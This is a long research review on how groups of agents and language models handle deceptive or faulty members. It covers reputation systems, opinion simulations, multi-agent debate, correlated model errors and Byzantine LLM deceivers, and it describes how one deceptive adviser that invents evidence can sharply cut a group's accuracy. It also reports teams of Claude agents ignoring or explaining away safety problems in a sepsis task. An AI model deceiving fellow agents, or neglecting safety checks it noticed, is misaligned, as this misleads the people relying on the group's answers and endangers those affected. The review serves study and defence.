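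In the example with favours, the protocol also keeps an account of what each member owes the community or is owed by it. Simple accounts failed because manipulators could hoard credit until honest members had too little left to trade with one another. Christiano's accounts weight each further unit of debt more heavily as a member's balance approaches zero. An honest member who is temporarily short of credit can therefore still trade, while a member who only takes favours soon loses influence.

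The protocol assumes that nobody can impersonate anyone else and that everyone can broadcast messages to the whole community. It also relies on honest members to follow the rules even when they would benefit from breaking them. Christiano lists this reliance as a limitation, along with the algorithm running centrally. Because each dishonest member adds to the possible losses, an attacker who can create identities freely can still make the guarantee worthless.

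### Why the answers have to come out

All these systems depend on feedback that the liars don't control. In Christiano's system, members feel the benefit of a favour or notice its absence. In the influence limiter, the user eventually watches the film. If a group learned about errors only by comparing members' reports, a coordinated majority of liars could make the honest members appear to cause the damage, as in the mirror-image problem discussed earlier.

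A deceiver can exploit any question whose answer never comes out. Suppose an adviser makes accurate predictions about next week's prices and false claims about a distant country's secret plans. The predictions earn trust that the group may extend to the claims, and the group never finds out they are false, so the trust remains. A cautious group would keep separate records for the two subjects and trust the adviser no more than a newcomer on the second, but then it would learn very little about that subject from anyone.

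Delays in getting answers also cause trouble. In the table above, the deceiver's allowance covered one lie that did 0.56 in damage. If the system applied the full allowance to each of ten unanswered questions, the deceiver could lie ten times before the first answer arrived and do 5.6 in damage. To prevent this, the system would have to divide the allowance among all unanswered questions, so honest members would also have less influence when answers were slow.

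Prost found that such feedback might be scarce in a proposed system for publishing and assessing scientific papers. The system calculates several measures of an author's reputation and ranks the author by the lowest, so inflating one measure doesn't help if another stays low. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of false identities and floods of generated papers lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. But honest authors' ranks also tracked the quality of their work less closely. And when one participant criticised another's work, the system rarely settled who was right, because the evidence needed was seldom available.

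### Learning from mostly untrusted data

A group can sometimes need only a few known answers if it considers many questions together. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant showed in 2017 how to learn from a dataset in which only a minority of entries are genuine and the rest may be anything. Their method first produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate, and then uses a small amount of trusted data to choose among them.

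A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose 1,000 people each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. At least 200 are honest and get everything right, and the rest may conspire in any way they like.

1. List every version of the sheet that at least 200 people handed in. There can be at most five, since each person hands in only one sheet, and the correct version must be among them.
2. Find a question on which two of the listed versions differ, and check its true answer.
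3. Cross out every version that got it wrong, and repeat until one version is left.

Each check rules out at least one version, so four checks are enough to establish all 100 answers, even if 80% of the people are liars. A majority vote could get every answer wrong, because the liars could agree on false ones. Without checks, no method could do better than the list, because the liars can split into four groups of 200 and make each group look exactly like the honest one.

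In practice, honest members make different mistakes, so their sheets would not be identical. Charikar and colleagues made the idea work when honest data vary, for example when the group estimates the averages of many quantities at once. The length of the list then depends on the share of the data that is honest, not on the total amount of data.

This method keeps no records, so nobody can gain from an earlier good record. Liars also gain nothing by being accurate on the questions that people usually check, as long as the group can check any question on which the candidates differ. If the liars differ from the honest members only on a question that nobody can check, the group is left with two or more versions and no way to choose. False identities cause damage here too. If the attacker adds another 1,000, the honest share falls from 20% to 10%, the list may contain ten versions instead of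 five, and the group may need nine checks.

### Simulations with deceivers

These methods have guarantees because their designers assumed the liars would behave in the worst possible way. Most simulations instead give the members a plausible everyday rule for trusting others, add some fairly simple deceivers, and measure the effect.

One everyday rule is to listen only to people whose opinions are close to one's own. In the bounded confidence model, each agent estimates a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates the estimate by

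new opinion = (1 − w) × (average of all opinions within ε of one's own) + w × truth

The average includes the agent's own opinion, ε is the greatest difference of opinion the agent tolerates, and w is the weight it gives to its own evidence about the truth. If everyone is honest and looks at the evidence, groups come very close to the truth even when w is only 0.1. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, added agents who lie about their opinions, agents who stick to one opinion, and agents who don't look for evidence. To study possible defences, they also let agents change ε.

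The formula alone shows how a liar can earn trust under this rule. Suppose the truth is 0.7, w is 0.1 and ε is 0.15, and nine honest agents have already reached 0.7. If a tenth agent then claims 0.42, the others ignore it because it is too far away. But if it first agrees with them and then lowers its claim to 0.42 in small steps, they keep including it in their average and follow it down to about 0.57. The liar's claim has a weight of 0.09, almost as much as the evidence's 0.1, because it makes up a tenth of an average that has a weight of 0.9. If the honest agents had ignored the evidence, they would have followed the liar all the way to 0.42.

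In simulations of groups of 20 and 50 agents, the philosopher Christoph Merdes found that the best rule for listening to others depends on who else is in the group. The agents each started with a piece of evidence and then exchanged opinions. Naive learners adopted the average of what they heard, while cautious learners also held on to their own evidence. Exaggerators overstated their opinion to pull the average towards it. A single exaggerator could steer naive learners completely and cautious ones only partly, but in groups without exaggerators, cautious learners never fully pooled what they knew. Groups were more accurate with a few rival exaggerators than with only one, presumably because the rivals pulled in different directions, but adding many made them less accurate again.

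Members can also respond to lies by trusting everyone less. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, tested this with the two-treatment problem described earlier, in which the new treatment succeeds 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. In groups of 64, all agents saw one another's reports. Some reported random results or reversed their own, calling each success a failure and each failure a success. The agents knew what share of the group was reliable but not who was. They either trusted every report fully or discounted every report to match that share.

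Ball and colleagues ran each combination 500 times. Among the runs that ended in agreement, the group chose the better treatment this often:

| Share of reliable agents | Random reports, full trust | Random reports, discounted | Reversed reports, full trust | Reversed reports, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 87.2% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 97.7% | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 70.0% | 96.9% | 1.8% | 93.8% |

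With no unreliable agents, the figure was 97.8%. Discounting therefore seems a very good defence, but the last figure in the table is puzzling. If a quarter of the agents report truthfully and the rest reverse their results, the new treatment will appear to work 49.95% of the time, so the reports as a whole favour the wrong treatment. Discounting them all equally should weaken this evidence without reversing it. Other researchers should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

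Ball and colleagues conclude that discounting is more accurate than full trust but usually slower. In their figures, it is slower only in some cases. When a quarter of the agents were reliable and the others reported at random, the median successful run took 1,315 rounds with discounting and 847 with full trust. But when three quarters were reliable and the others reversed their results, discounting took 415 rounds and full trust took 610.

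They also simulated a network of 1,005 people based on emails at a European research institution. When the ten best-connected people, 1% of the network, reversed their results, the median time for average belief in the truth to reach 0.7 rose from 1,250 rounds to 2,000. Each version was run only ten times. The result suggests that a deceiver would gain a lot by earning a central position first, but the liars in this study lied from the beginning without having to earn anything, and nobody kept a record of them.

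In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), agents talk only about how honest each of them is, and each wants to seem as honest as possible. A listener judges a statement by the speaker's reputation and by how well it fits the listener's own beliefs. Liars therefore try to work out what the listener believes and repeat a slightly altered version of it. They also praise agents who speak well of them and disparage those who don't. The main independent clue is that most agents have a 10% chance of blushing when they lie, but such an agent still has a 35% chance of never blushing in ten lies.

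Some liars target the most respected agents, while others flatter their listeners or talk mostly about themselves. Enßlin and colleagues report that echo chambers and self-deception arose, that some deceivers came to benefit from one another's lies, and that a group's opinions could freeze. They trace these effects to the agents' limited memories. Each agent reduces everything it has heard about another agent's honesty to two numbers, roughly counts of that agent's honest and dishonest statements. When it discovers that an informant is a liar, it can't remove what that informant said about others. Dragoni's agents could, because they kept every statement with its source. The game's designers warn that some of its effects may just result from their modelling choices.

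Agents can also learn from experience whom to ignore. In the study by Fung and colleagues mentioned earlier, agents sat on a square grid and repeatedly copied a value at random from themselves or a neighbour they trusted. Unreliable agents always sent the false value. After 20,000 training rounds, the agents were still not good at telling reliable neighbours from unreliable ones. They trusted few neighbours of either kind and often kept their own value, which worked reasonably well because most started with the true one.

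The agents' training would not have protected them from a neighbour that sent the true value throughout training and the false one afterwards. An agent decided whom to trust based only on which neighbours it trusted at that moment, not on anything they had said. It had learned about each neighbour from the rewards it received during training, so a neighbour that began lying afterwards would have kept whatever trust it had gained.

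## How do groups of language models cope with faulty or deceptive members?

Groups of language models often cope badly. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, honest models failed to agree on a number more than half the time, and one deceiver could cancel the benefit of working together. Models from different companies also made many of the same mistakes, which neither voting nor discussion can easily correct. Simple filters worked well, but mostly against unsophisticated deceivers.

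A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so several copies of one model can give different answers to the same question. Developers combine copies, or different models, in four main ways:

- Vote: each member answers separately, and a program counts the answers.
- Debate: each member answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After a few rounds, a vote usually decides.
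- Layers: several members write answers, a second set reads these and writes improved ones, and a final model writes the group's answer.
- Division of labour: a manager splits a task into parts and gives each part to a different member.

Dragoni's agents followed a written rule for revising their beliefs, so researchers can calculate what they will do. Language models have no such rule. How much each one relies on the others depends on the messages it receives, and researchers have to find out by experiment what the group will do.

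### Does debate beat a vote?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of talking from the effect of simply having several answers. Groups of five copies of one model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The average accuracy was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
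| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates tended to do worse. On arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time, and a vote among five copies was right 99% of the time. When all five read one another's answers, the group was right 76% of the time after two rounds of debate and 67% after five rounds. Debate beat voting on some tests, such as the medical questions, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% or 82% with debate and 79% with a vote.

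Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a theorem. In their model, each member keeps a tally of points for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. After each round, the member adds one point for each answer it receives and one for its own. A member with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. If it counts five answers, its own and four from members like itself, it will on average add three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one, giving a tally of six to four, which is still 60%. One round may raise this to 70% or lower it to 50%, but the average stays at 60%, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale. By contrast, a vote on the first answers of five such members is right 68% of the time, as in Condorcet's theorem.

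The theorem describes members who count answers and ignore arguments. It does not explain the arithmetic result, because a group that reached agreement through neutral debate would still have been right about 81% of the time. Something in those discussions led members to abandon correct answers.

Debate stops being neutral when a member can recognise a good argument. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate moves members towards the truth on average if they give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift for models that training has made better at critiquing what they read. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), other researchers proved in 2025 that debate can outperform voting under certain conditions. These theorems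 are compatible with the one about neutral debate because they make different assumptions about how members use the messages.

Newer models may meet the more favourable assumptions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) tested two small models with the same procedure and found that debate gave Qwen2.5-3B little gain over a vote but gave the later Qwen3-4B a persistent one. Debate also helped more when the first answers more often included a correct one that the vote had missed. So the results of Choi and colleagues, who used models from 2024, are a poor guide to what current models can do in a debate.

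Attempts to improve debate show how much its success depends on an outside check. Qwen2.5-7B reached 83% accuracy after five rounds when members who had found the right answer were made to keep it, but this method requires knowing the right answer. One practical substitute had members keep an answer that matched the majority's, and another had them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised average accuracy to about 76%, no better than a majority vote.

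### Models that make the same mistakes

Voting corrects mistakes that members make at random, but not mistakes they share. A vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in arithmetic, where a copy may make a mistake on one attempt but not on the next. It added less than one point on medical questions, presumably because copies of the same model have the same gaps in their knowledge.

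Errors made by models from different companies are far from independent, which limits the benefit of combining them in a group. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong answers to choose from. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

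Kim and colleagues found that when two models both erred, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for company and design. This may be partly because accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, and such questions often have one especially plausible wrong answer. Whatever the cause, a group's most accurate members will tend to support one another's mistakes.

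*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests that this is because the companies train on much of the same internet text, then adjust the models in similar ways using people's ratings, and because the models have similar designs. However, the correlations exaggerate the problem. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common, because on every question they are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

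Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what shared errors cost a panel. Nine models from seven companies, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, judged how pairs of sentences were related. For each pair, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had said. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is

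effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of 1,000 pairs, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. By this formula, adding similar judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time. Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% alone, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

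Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy, and also the method of Dawid and Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, because, as noted earlier, they assume independent errors. Some of the shared errors may be a matter of convention, since in about half of the cases where all nine judges failed, they saw a contradiction that most human readers did not. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes when it compared pairs of chatbot answers.

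Averages over pairs of models can still understate how often every member of a group fails at once. This limits any group that picks one of its members' answers, because it cannot be right when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happened for 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The limit does not apply when members work together to reach an answer that none of them had proposed.

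Below that limit, the difficulty is telling which member is right. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the best model was right on 92.3% of a mixed set of questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen trained several programs to predict which model to believe on each question, but none closed a meaningful part of the gap between those two figures. GPT-5-mini, asked to choose after reading a summary of every model's strengths, picked the same model every time.

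### Why a different company's model is a weak safeguard

Developers often have one model check another and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this fails. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

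p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%. So making checkers more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated.

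Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

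They also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The method is to give both models a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one. Dragoni's agents had the same limitation, since they too could detect errors only through contradictions.

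When members make enough of the same errors, a majority vote can entrench the wrong answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof of this for language models and proposes considering members' behavior during the debate, as well as their votes, before deciding whether to overrule the majority.

### Can models agree on a number?

The studies described so far measured correctness. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested only agreement, in a task with no right answer. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and gains nothing from the group choosing one number over another. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then have the same number and one of them started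 with it.

The task is easy for a conventional program. If everyone is honest, each agent can announce its number and adopt the lowest one it hears, and the group will agree after one round. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without deceivers. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

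Merely warning Qwen3-14B that there might be malicious agents caused some of the harm. When there were none, it succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning in the prompt and 75.4% without it. It also took half as long without the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse, although one in nine is far below the theorems' limit of a third and the deceivers could not send different messages to different agents. When the honest agents failed, they nearly always ran out of time rather than settling on a bad value. That may be partly because the deceivers were told to prevent agreement, so the experiment is weaker evidence about deceivers that want the group to settle on a particular number.

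Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, repeated the exercise with fifteen honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B and added the old remedy of filtering out extreme numbers. Before each agent saw the others' numbers, a program removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were deceivers. In batches of ten trials with two deceivers, groups without the filter agreed in zero to eight trials, depending on the settings, while groups with the filter agreed in all ten.

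The filter helped even when every agent was honest. All ten groups agreed with a filter set for six deceivers, compared with six out of ten without it. Removing the extremes narrows the range of numbers the agents have to argue over.

This was an easy test of the filter, because the deceivers were told to push towards the ends of the scale and did not know that a program would delete such values. As we saw earlier, a moderate lie gets past this kind of filter. Both studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B suggests that stronger models might agree much more often. Neither result shows that what a group agrees on would be true.

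### What one deceiver does to the answer

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured how deceptive members affect the correctness of answers from a layered group, in which three models advised a second set of three, which advised a final model. In the most severe test, the group answered 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each adviser received only part of the text, and the final model, Mixtral-8x22B, received none of it.

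The deceiver was one of the three advisers that reported directly to the final model. It argued for a chosen wrong answer and against the right one, and it could invent evidence. Accuracy fell from 93% to 44%, close to the 38% that the final model scored by guessing without advice. Removing the deceiver, along with its part of the text, raised accuracy by 45 points, so the lies did far more harm than the loss of that text.

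One such deceiver did less damage when every adviser had the whole text. Accuracy fell from 97% to 88% with Llama-3.1-70B as the final model, and from 99% to 92% with the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. When four of the six advisers were deceivers, each model was right only about a third of the time.

A second test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests, and measured how often a judging model preferred the group's response to one from an earlier GPT-4, which reflects quality more than truth. The layered group won 49.2% of the comparisons, after a correction for response length. With one deceiver, it won 37.9%, slightly less than the 38.1% that its final model, Llama-3.1-70B, won alone.

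Wolf and colleagues tried four defences, partly inspired by the elaborate elections of the Doge of Venice, which alternated voting with drawing lots. Their results on the questions about long texts were:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the final model which advisers' texts resemble one another | 55% |
| Ask the final model once for every possible subset of its advisers, then take a vote | 61% |
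| Do the same, but drop the smaller of two clusters of answers and ask once more | 80% |
| Sort the advisers' texts into two clusters and drop the smaller one | 82% |

The last two also restored the full score on AlpacaEval. With three advisers, the most efficient and effective defence amounts to ignoring the one who disagrees with the other two. This works if the honest advisers say similar things, as they did in the questions about texts, because the experimenters had told them the correct answer. In a real group, the adviser who disagrees may be the only one who is right. The earlier results on shared errors suggest this will happen fairly often.

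### Judging other members' answers

Another defence is for each member to examine what the others say. Lee, Yun and colleagues, whose broad definition of a fault came up earlier, designed a procedure for this in 2026. Each member answers the question and then repeats three steps:

1. Score every neighbour's answer, and its own, between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. Among the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, drop the lowest F.
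3. Answer again after reading the rest.

An earlier method had members report their own confidence, which a liar can set to the maximum. In Lee and colleagues' method, a liar has to write something that the reader finds convincing. Their method also requires the kind of well-linked network that trimmed averaging needs, so that every member still has at least one neighbour to hear from after dropping F of them.

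They tested both methods with seven members and six rounds of discussion. In the first three tests below, there were four strong models, two weak ones and one deceiver. In the last there were four strong models and three deceivers. The deceivers sent wrong or irrelevant answers and claimed complete confidence. With everyone linked to everyone, the strong members' accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Strong model | Self-reported confidence | Members score one another |
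|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% to 47% | 68% to 72% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

Having members score one another is clearly much safer than trusting what they say about themselves. The large difference is unsurprising, though, because the attack targeted exactly the weakness of the older method. It matters more that the strong members lost accuracy in three of the four tests even with the better method. In the last test, four of the seven first answers were always correct, so a majority vote before any discussion would have been right every time, and discussion could only lower the group's accuracy.

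Weak members sometimes benefited. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, rose from 42% to 55% on MATH-500. Communication similarly helped the incompetent agents in Dragoni's experiment, but here the competent ones also improved slightly.

The method depends on members' ability to recognise a correct answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident member may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They also tested only one kind of deceiver, in groups of seven and nine. A deceiver that writes plausible false arguments, like the one in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, would be a harder test.

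### Members who check less because others might

A group can also fail when no member lies or believes anything false. Social psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people in a group each do less to prevent a harm than they would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for this effect in teams of Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026).

In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not talk to one another. Each arrangement ran about 30 times per model.

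The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models.

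These scores measure how the agents chose between two goals, not whether their beliefs were true. A team that missed more patients also saved more money. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows what the same model does when it sees the whole problem.

To find the cause, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did less of all three. The programmers mostly kept to their own part, and those who saw a problem more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The next table gives the advantage of each arrangement over the ordinary team in the sepsis task, in percentage points, and how much of it was left after allowing for those three behaviours:

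| Arrangement | Advantage | Left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with one member in charge of safety | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both the safety lead and the document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

So most of the single agent's advantage was associated with more checking. The document worked differently, apparently by making each programmer more cautious within their own part. This evidence has two weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 knew how each run had ended, which may have made it more inclined to see neglect in the bad ones, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. Also, in the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

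Several natural remedies were unreliable, including having members review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole. The most reliable remedy was to combine the document with one safety lead who could change any file. This brought teams close to the single agent's level in both tasks for nearly every model. A similar arrangement worked for teams of Opus 4.1 that wrote business proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

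When eight members are each responsible for everything, each can assume that another will run the test. This may weaken peer review, even though it does not depend on any one member. However, all the agents in these experiments were cooperative. If a group did include a deceiver, replacing a safety lead who can change any file would help the deceiver most.

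## Which parts of the problem do simulations of this kind leave unsolved?

Most simulations give each member one fixed level of competence, let members exchange conclusions but not reasons, and assume that checking the truth takes no resources. Researchers have made some progress in replacing the first two assumptions with more realistic ones, but less on members who work together to deceive the others, on who will supply the resources for checking, and on questions whose answers never become known. They disagree about how much a simulation can establish about real groups.

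### Members who know some subjects and not others

Dragoni's agents drew on correct knowledge at the same rate on every topic. Suppose instead that a doctor, a jeweller and a mechanic are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other two. On an even mix of yes-or-no questions from the three fields, each is right 63% of the time, so a group that keeps one rating per member cannot tell them apart. A majority vote is right 70% of the time if their errors are independent, but a group that followed the right specialist on each question would be right 90% of the time.

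Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, proposed a way to limit trust to a subject. In Hunter's example, a doctor tells a patient, "you have a throat infection, and the jewel in your necklace is not a diamond." The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the necklace. There are four possible situations, since the patient may be sick or healthy and the diamond real or fake. For each source, the patient groups together the situations that they do not trust the source to tell apart. For the doctor, the two situations in which the patient is sick form one group, and the two in which the patient is healthy form another. The patient then takes two steps:

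1. Widen the report to cover every situation in the same group as one that fits it. "Sick, and not a diamond" becomes simply "sick".
2. Accept the widened report, changing other beliefs as little as possible.

A patient who first believed "I am healthy and the diamond is real" now believes "I am sick and the diamond is real". If a jeweller had made the same two statements, the patient would now believe "I am healthy and the diamond is fake". The groups can also be narrower than a whole subject. Hunter mentions a doctor who is an expert on lung infections in factory workers but not in the crew of a space shuttle.

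In this method, the patient has to know in advance who is an expert on what. Hunter and Tadey's program in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (2023) learns this from past reports. For each pair of situations, it stores a number for how much a listener trusts a source to tell them apart. In one example, a listener trusts a radio announcer at level 4 to tell sunny days from others and at level 2 to tell humid sunny days from dry ones. If the listener ignores any distinction with a level of 3 or less, they trust the announcer on sunshine but not on humidity. A correct report of sunshine raises the 4 to a 5, while a false one lowers it to a 3, after which the listener ignores the announcer on sunshine too.

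Someone outside the program has to tell it which reports were true. By default, it also rewards members for reporting a lot. A member with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones gains 20 points, while one with ten right answers and no wrong ones gains only ten. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 situations and more than half a million pairs of situations, and Hunter and Tadey found that revising beliefs at this scale took prohibitively long.

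In *Who's the Expert?* (2022), Singleton and Booth tackle a harder version of the problem, in which a listener must work out the facts and many sources' areas of expertise at the same time. They assume that a source's expertise is the same in every case, so a doctor who can diagnose one patient's illness can diagnose another's. They note that this assumption may not suit cases that arise at different times, because expertise can change.

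A track record alone cannot settle how widely to trust someone, because it covers only the questions that have come up. A member's explanation of how they know can help. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave language models a 20-week log of an informant's forecasts. The log was the same in every case, but some informants credited their forecasts to a measuring post and others to a river spirit. In the main condition, every model relied less on the accurate informant for questions about natural causes when the informant credited the spirit. Their trust in the same informant on spiritual matters rose by 1.1 points at most. The models therefore used the explanation mainly as a reason to trust the informant on fewer subjects.

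### Ignorance and dishonesty

Hunter's method can account for a doctor's ignorance about jewels, but not for a doctor inventing an infection to sell a treatment. Hunter acknowledged in 2014 that the framework did not deal explicitly with deception, and that later work would have to distinguish trust in someone's expertise from trust in their honesty. The distinction matters because a doctor's ignorant remark about a necklace is no reason to doubt their diagnosis, but if you suspect the doctor of lying, Hunter argues, you have little reason to believe any part of the message.

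Trusting someone only on a particular subject can even give them a reason to lie. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, proved that agents can sometimes gain by misleading a listener who limits trust in this way. Suppose a patient thinks that only a fake diamond in a cheap setting could make them ill. The doctor sees that the patient is healthy and the diamond is fake. If the doctor says so, the patient will ignore the part about the diamond. The doctor can convince the patient that the diamond is fake only by falsely saying "you are ill".

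Hunter's *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (2024) describes a method that updates trust and beliefs together. For example, an investigator at a crime scene trusts Juan but not Alma. Alma reports that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan denies both. When the investigator finds a crowbar, they stop trusting Juan and start trusting Alma, so they now believe her earlier report that someone forced the door.

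If Juan starts with a stronger reputation, the mistake does not discredit him. In Hunter's example, he and Alma then have the same rating, and the investigator sides with Juan about the door only because he spoke second. Dragoni had objected to this kind of order effect. The method also gives each person one rating for all subjects. Hunter lists combining it with subject-specific trust as future work, and describes the current software as suitable only for small toy problems.

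A single rating can't distinguish ignorance from dishonesty, but a more detailed record can help. An adviser who predicted whether each of 20 shares would rise, and was right about 11, appears to know almost nothing. But if they were right about eight of the ten shares they did not own and only three of the ten they did, this suggests they know the market well but lie for profit. Ten predictions of each kind are too few to be sure, and the listener has to find out which shares the adviser owned and what happened to the prices.

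*Epistemic trust* (Shafto and colleagues, 2012) models a learner who draws this distinction, estimating an informant's knowledge and helpfulness separately while also learning about the world. The model reproduces several behaviours seen in young children, including trusting informants who have been accurate or who agree with one another, and distrusting those with bad intentions. Eaves and Shafto later fitted the model to a wider range of studies and found that children's reasoning about an informant's intentions clearly develops with age, while their reasoning about an informant's knowledge hardly changes. However, the model describes a single learner and leaves open what would happen if every member of a group reasoned this way about all the others.

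### Groups that exchange reasons

Pesonen (2022), in *Argumentation, cognition, and the epistemic benefits of cognitive diversity*, distinguishes two ways a group can think. In distributed processing, members work on their own and pass on their results, without changing how anyone else reasons. In social processing, members reason partly by interacting, such as by asking for reasons and objecting to them. Suppose you and I support rival theories, and each of us runs one of two experiments that will decide between them. Running the experiments and combining the results is distributed processing. Our earlier discussion, in which we worked out that these two experiments would settle the matter, was probably social processing.

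Pesonen points out that most simulations of group reasoning model only distributed processing. In Zollman's networks, for example, researchers see one another's results but never question the quality of an experiment.

The omission matters because discussion can do something that no vote can. The best evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, and nothing behind the 4 could.

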